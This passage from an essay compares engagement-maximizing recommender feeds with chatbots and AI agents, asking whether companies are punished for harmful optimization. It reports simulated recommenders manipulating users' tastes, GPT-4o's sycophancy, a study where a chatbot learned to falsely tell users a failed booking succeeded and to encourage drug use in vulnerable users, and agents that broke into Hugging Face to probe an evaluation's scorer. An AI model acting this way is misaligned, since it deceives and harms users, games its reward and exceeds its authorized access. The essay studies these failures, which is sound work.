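| Her original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes she would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its choices were worthless by the user's original tastes. The penalty largely solved that problem but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is larger than the roughly 20% of users' time that Facebook lost with a chronological feed. The penalized system got about 8% less engagement than the myopic one. A company would therefore lose much less engagement by avoiding manipulation from the start than by giving it up later.

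These results depend on how tastes change in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that this may not happen in real settings. They also write that nobody has measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied political posts in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They use "user tampering" to mean that a system manipulates people's opinions to increase engagement later. They define a system as exploiting tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had recommendations not affected users' preferences.

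Their system made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Seeing right-wing posts made that user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%.

Showing her a right-wing post therefore immediately lowers expected clicks by 0.3. With 20 recommendations left, that loss is worthwhile if the post raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post by more than 1.5 percentage points. A myopic system would never give up immediate clicks for later ones, but the reinforcement-learning system did. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying her political side, the second quarter mostly showing her right-wing posts, and the second half mostly showing her left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing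 users and didn't use this strategy on the centrist, since it had no way to change her.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, citing research on social media. The system learned to exploit the effect, but that does not show that real people react this way. Reducing like-minded posts did not significantly change polarization in the Meta experiments, so the effect may often be weak or absent.

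Tampering also earned only about as much reward as a simple policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whatever had worked best. Yet the algorithm learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A company could therefore end up with a manipulative system even if manipulation added almost nothing to its revenue, in which case it could remove the manipulation without losing much revenue.

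### How deployed rankers differ

Most real feeds are closer to the myopic system. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a paper from Google Research, says that "most practical recommenders of any import" optimize individual recommendations myopically. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as typically "greedy one-step models" and warns that moving them to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Such feeds do not compute ways to change their users. Narayanan says that platforms employ many psychologists, but that little of their knowledge goes into the ranking algorithms.

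However, the difference is shrinking. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system at Spotify that predicts how strong a listening habit a recommendation will start. The system increased use of the app in repeated tests. A new habit changes the user, though in this case she may be glad of it. Facebook has also tried using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications.

A company can do some of the long-term optimizing itself by testing many versions of a myopic ranker and keeping the ones that bring people back. It could end up choosing a version that happens to make users more predictable, without knowing why that version did better. But this search is slow, because companies can rarely run a test for six months. Optimizing over a longer period can also favor restraint. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term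 but lowered it over a year.

Another objection is that people wrote many of a feed's rules by hand, including its demotions and ranking weights. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X said its January 2026 release had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". But the weights and several demotions were still in the code X published in August.

Hand-written rules do limit maximization, but companies may weaken them when they reduce engagement too much. In early 2021, Facebook trained a model to identify posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Such rules do not clearly distinguish feeds from other AI, because companies put rules on chatbots and agents too. In both cases, companies have to decide how much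 of the objective to give up to enforce the rules.

### Chatbots trained on approval

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior. A platform's weights similarly shape its feed. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

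OpenAI's tests had not revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the numbers and released it. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". YouTube had made a similar mistake when it ranked videos by clicks.

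OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than Facebook corrected its 2018 ranking. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future releases. The old version was ready to use, and OpenAI had no advertising business in ChatGPT that depended on longer conversations.

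ChatGPT's audience grew after the episode. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, and by August 2026 the company reported more than a billion. Some users preferred the agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested where such training could lead. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to get approval. For example, when a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and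 gave bad ratings to bad news.

In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for agreeing. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the chatbot behaved normally with the others. If 2% of ChatGPT's users were vulnerable, that would be more than 20 million people, but the company's averages might not reveal the harm. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

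These results share a weakness with the recommender simulations because the users were simulated, in this case by other language models. The vulnerable users also came with descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent, which would make them easier to identify than real people. But the chatbot learned to target them by itself, and it needed no long-term plan to do so. The study therefore supports the bold version of Russell's claim for chatbots better than the evidence from real feeds supports it for recommender systems. Williams and colleagues note that recommender systems are trained in much the same way, and they expect similar commercial incentives to influence chatbots.

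### Companion apps

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct interest in engagement. Irvine and colleagues trained a chatbot on the Chai app to favor replies that kept people talking (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Like Instagram's test of Reels, this is evidence that the market rewards a more absorbing product, at least at first.

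Penalties followed fairly quickly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

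Character.AI stopped offering its main product to minors 13 months after the first of these lawsuits. Meta accepted a two-hour limit for teenagers almost three years after the states sued and nearly five years after the Facebook Files. A small company has less money for a long legal fight, but the evidence also differed, because a transcript records exactly what a chatbot told a child. The company's own software wrote those words, so the company has a harder time claiming the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms for users' posts.

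OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month but denied responsibility. ChatGPT kept growing, as Facebook did through its scandals.

### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. This gave the company a reason to care how much people used ChatGPT that it did not have during the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the advertising business reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

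Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business, providing about 2.5% of its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. It brings in less than $1 a year for each weekly user, compared with about $56 for each of Meta's daily users. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that fewer than half of eligible users see any ads, even in the most established markets.

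There is no clear sign yet that advertising has made ChatGPT more absorbing. Average daily time per active user fell from 25.2 minutes to 20.6 between early March and mid-May 2026, according to Apptopia figures in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* (2026). The figures cover only the first months of the ad business and do not show that ads caused the fall.

OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations may also be weaker than Meta's incentive to prolong scrolling. ChatGPT shows advertisements when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, and most advertisers pay for clicks or results. A short conversation about running shoes can therefore earn more than a long one about personal troubles. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps them away from emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Asianet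 Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If it keeps both promises, much of the most compulsive use will earn no advertising revenue, though it could still help OpenAI sell subscriptions and bring people back.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, keeps its chatbot Claude free of advertisements. The company earned $11.6 billion in the June quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Unilateral restraint has therefore not prevented Anthropic from leading this market. But Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which pay for work and benefit little from a chatbot that prolongs conversations with their employees.

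### Conditions for punishment

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The table compares this attack with the very different harms from feeds and chatbots.

| Condition | Feeds | Chatbots | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hard to see in any one post | Sometimes obvious in one conversation | The victim disclosed it within days |
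| Attribution | Creators, friends and family life also play a part | A transcript records the model's words | OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Speed | Months or years | Days for flattery, months for dependence | Days |
| Who bears it | Heavy users, teenagers and the public | Mostly the user and her family | Another company |
| Switching | Difficult, because friends stay behind | Easy, unless the user is attached to one model | No help to a victim that is not a user |

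The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20. On August 18, 29 days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. By comparison, Facebook took about a year and a half after BuzzFeed's complaint to reduce the boost for even some reshares.

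The comparison is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI, because pausing training does not take a product away from paying customers, whereas changing a feed affects revenue immediately. The pause was also the company's own decision, so it is evidence of fast correction but not of punishment by courts or customers. Even so, the attack made a penalty both more likely and potentially larger, the two things deterrence requires, without anyone having to prove a statistical link between a product and a teenager's depression.

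The attack also fits the argument's first two premises unusually well. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They were pursuing a measured score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect that the score didn't measure.

People can leave a chatbot without losing touch with their friends, so bad advice should hurt a chatbot's owner more than a bad feed hurts Meta. But they can just as easily leave a chatbot that tells them unwelcome truths. Competition therefore puts honest chatbots at a disadvantage whenever users prefer flattery, and OpenAI's tests suggest that some do.

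Harms to society as a whole are the least likely to make a company lose users. Narayanan points out that no test on a sample of users can detect them, because they also affect the comparison group and people who never use the product. The same would be true of the harm from an AI agent that damaged public trust or crowded out honest businesses.

### Lessons from one industry

The lesson that carries over best is that a company's own measurements can favor a harmful product, as clicks did at YouTube and thumbs-up ratings did at OpenAI. Neither company set out to do harm. Customers are also unlikely to leave over a harm they cannot see or that falls on someone else. AI companies may accept limits more readily if their rivals must accept them too, as with Meta's contingent payment.

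The platforms' experience is a poor guide to how soon an AI company would face penalties. Meta profited for years before its large settlements because the harm was slow and disputed, but a company whose agent broke into computers or emptied bank accounts would probably face penalties sooner. Recommender systems also only chose from posts that people had already written, and an engineer could change the weights at any time. A capable agent can take irreversible actions, such as publishing stolen data. A later fine may deter other companies but cannot undo the damage, and the history of feeds contains no case of such irreversible damage.

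The evidence also comes from only one industry. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X copied one another, sold advertisements to many of the same companies and grew under the same American immunity law, so they are not five independent tests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that maximizing AI is generally profitable, and that an industry like this one is twice as likely to appear if that is true. Seeing one such industry should raise her estimate to 67%. Wrongly counting the five platforms as independent cases would raise it to 97%.

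Other industries could serve as precedents for either reward or punishment. Cigarette companies remained profitable for decades after scientists linked smoking to cancer. In March 2019, by contrast, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash.
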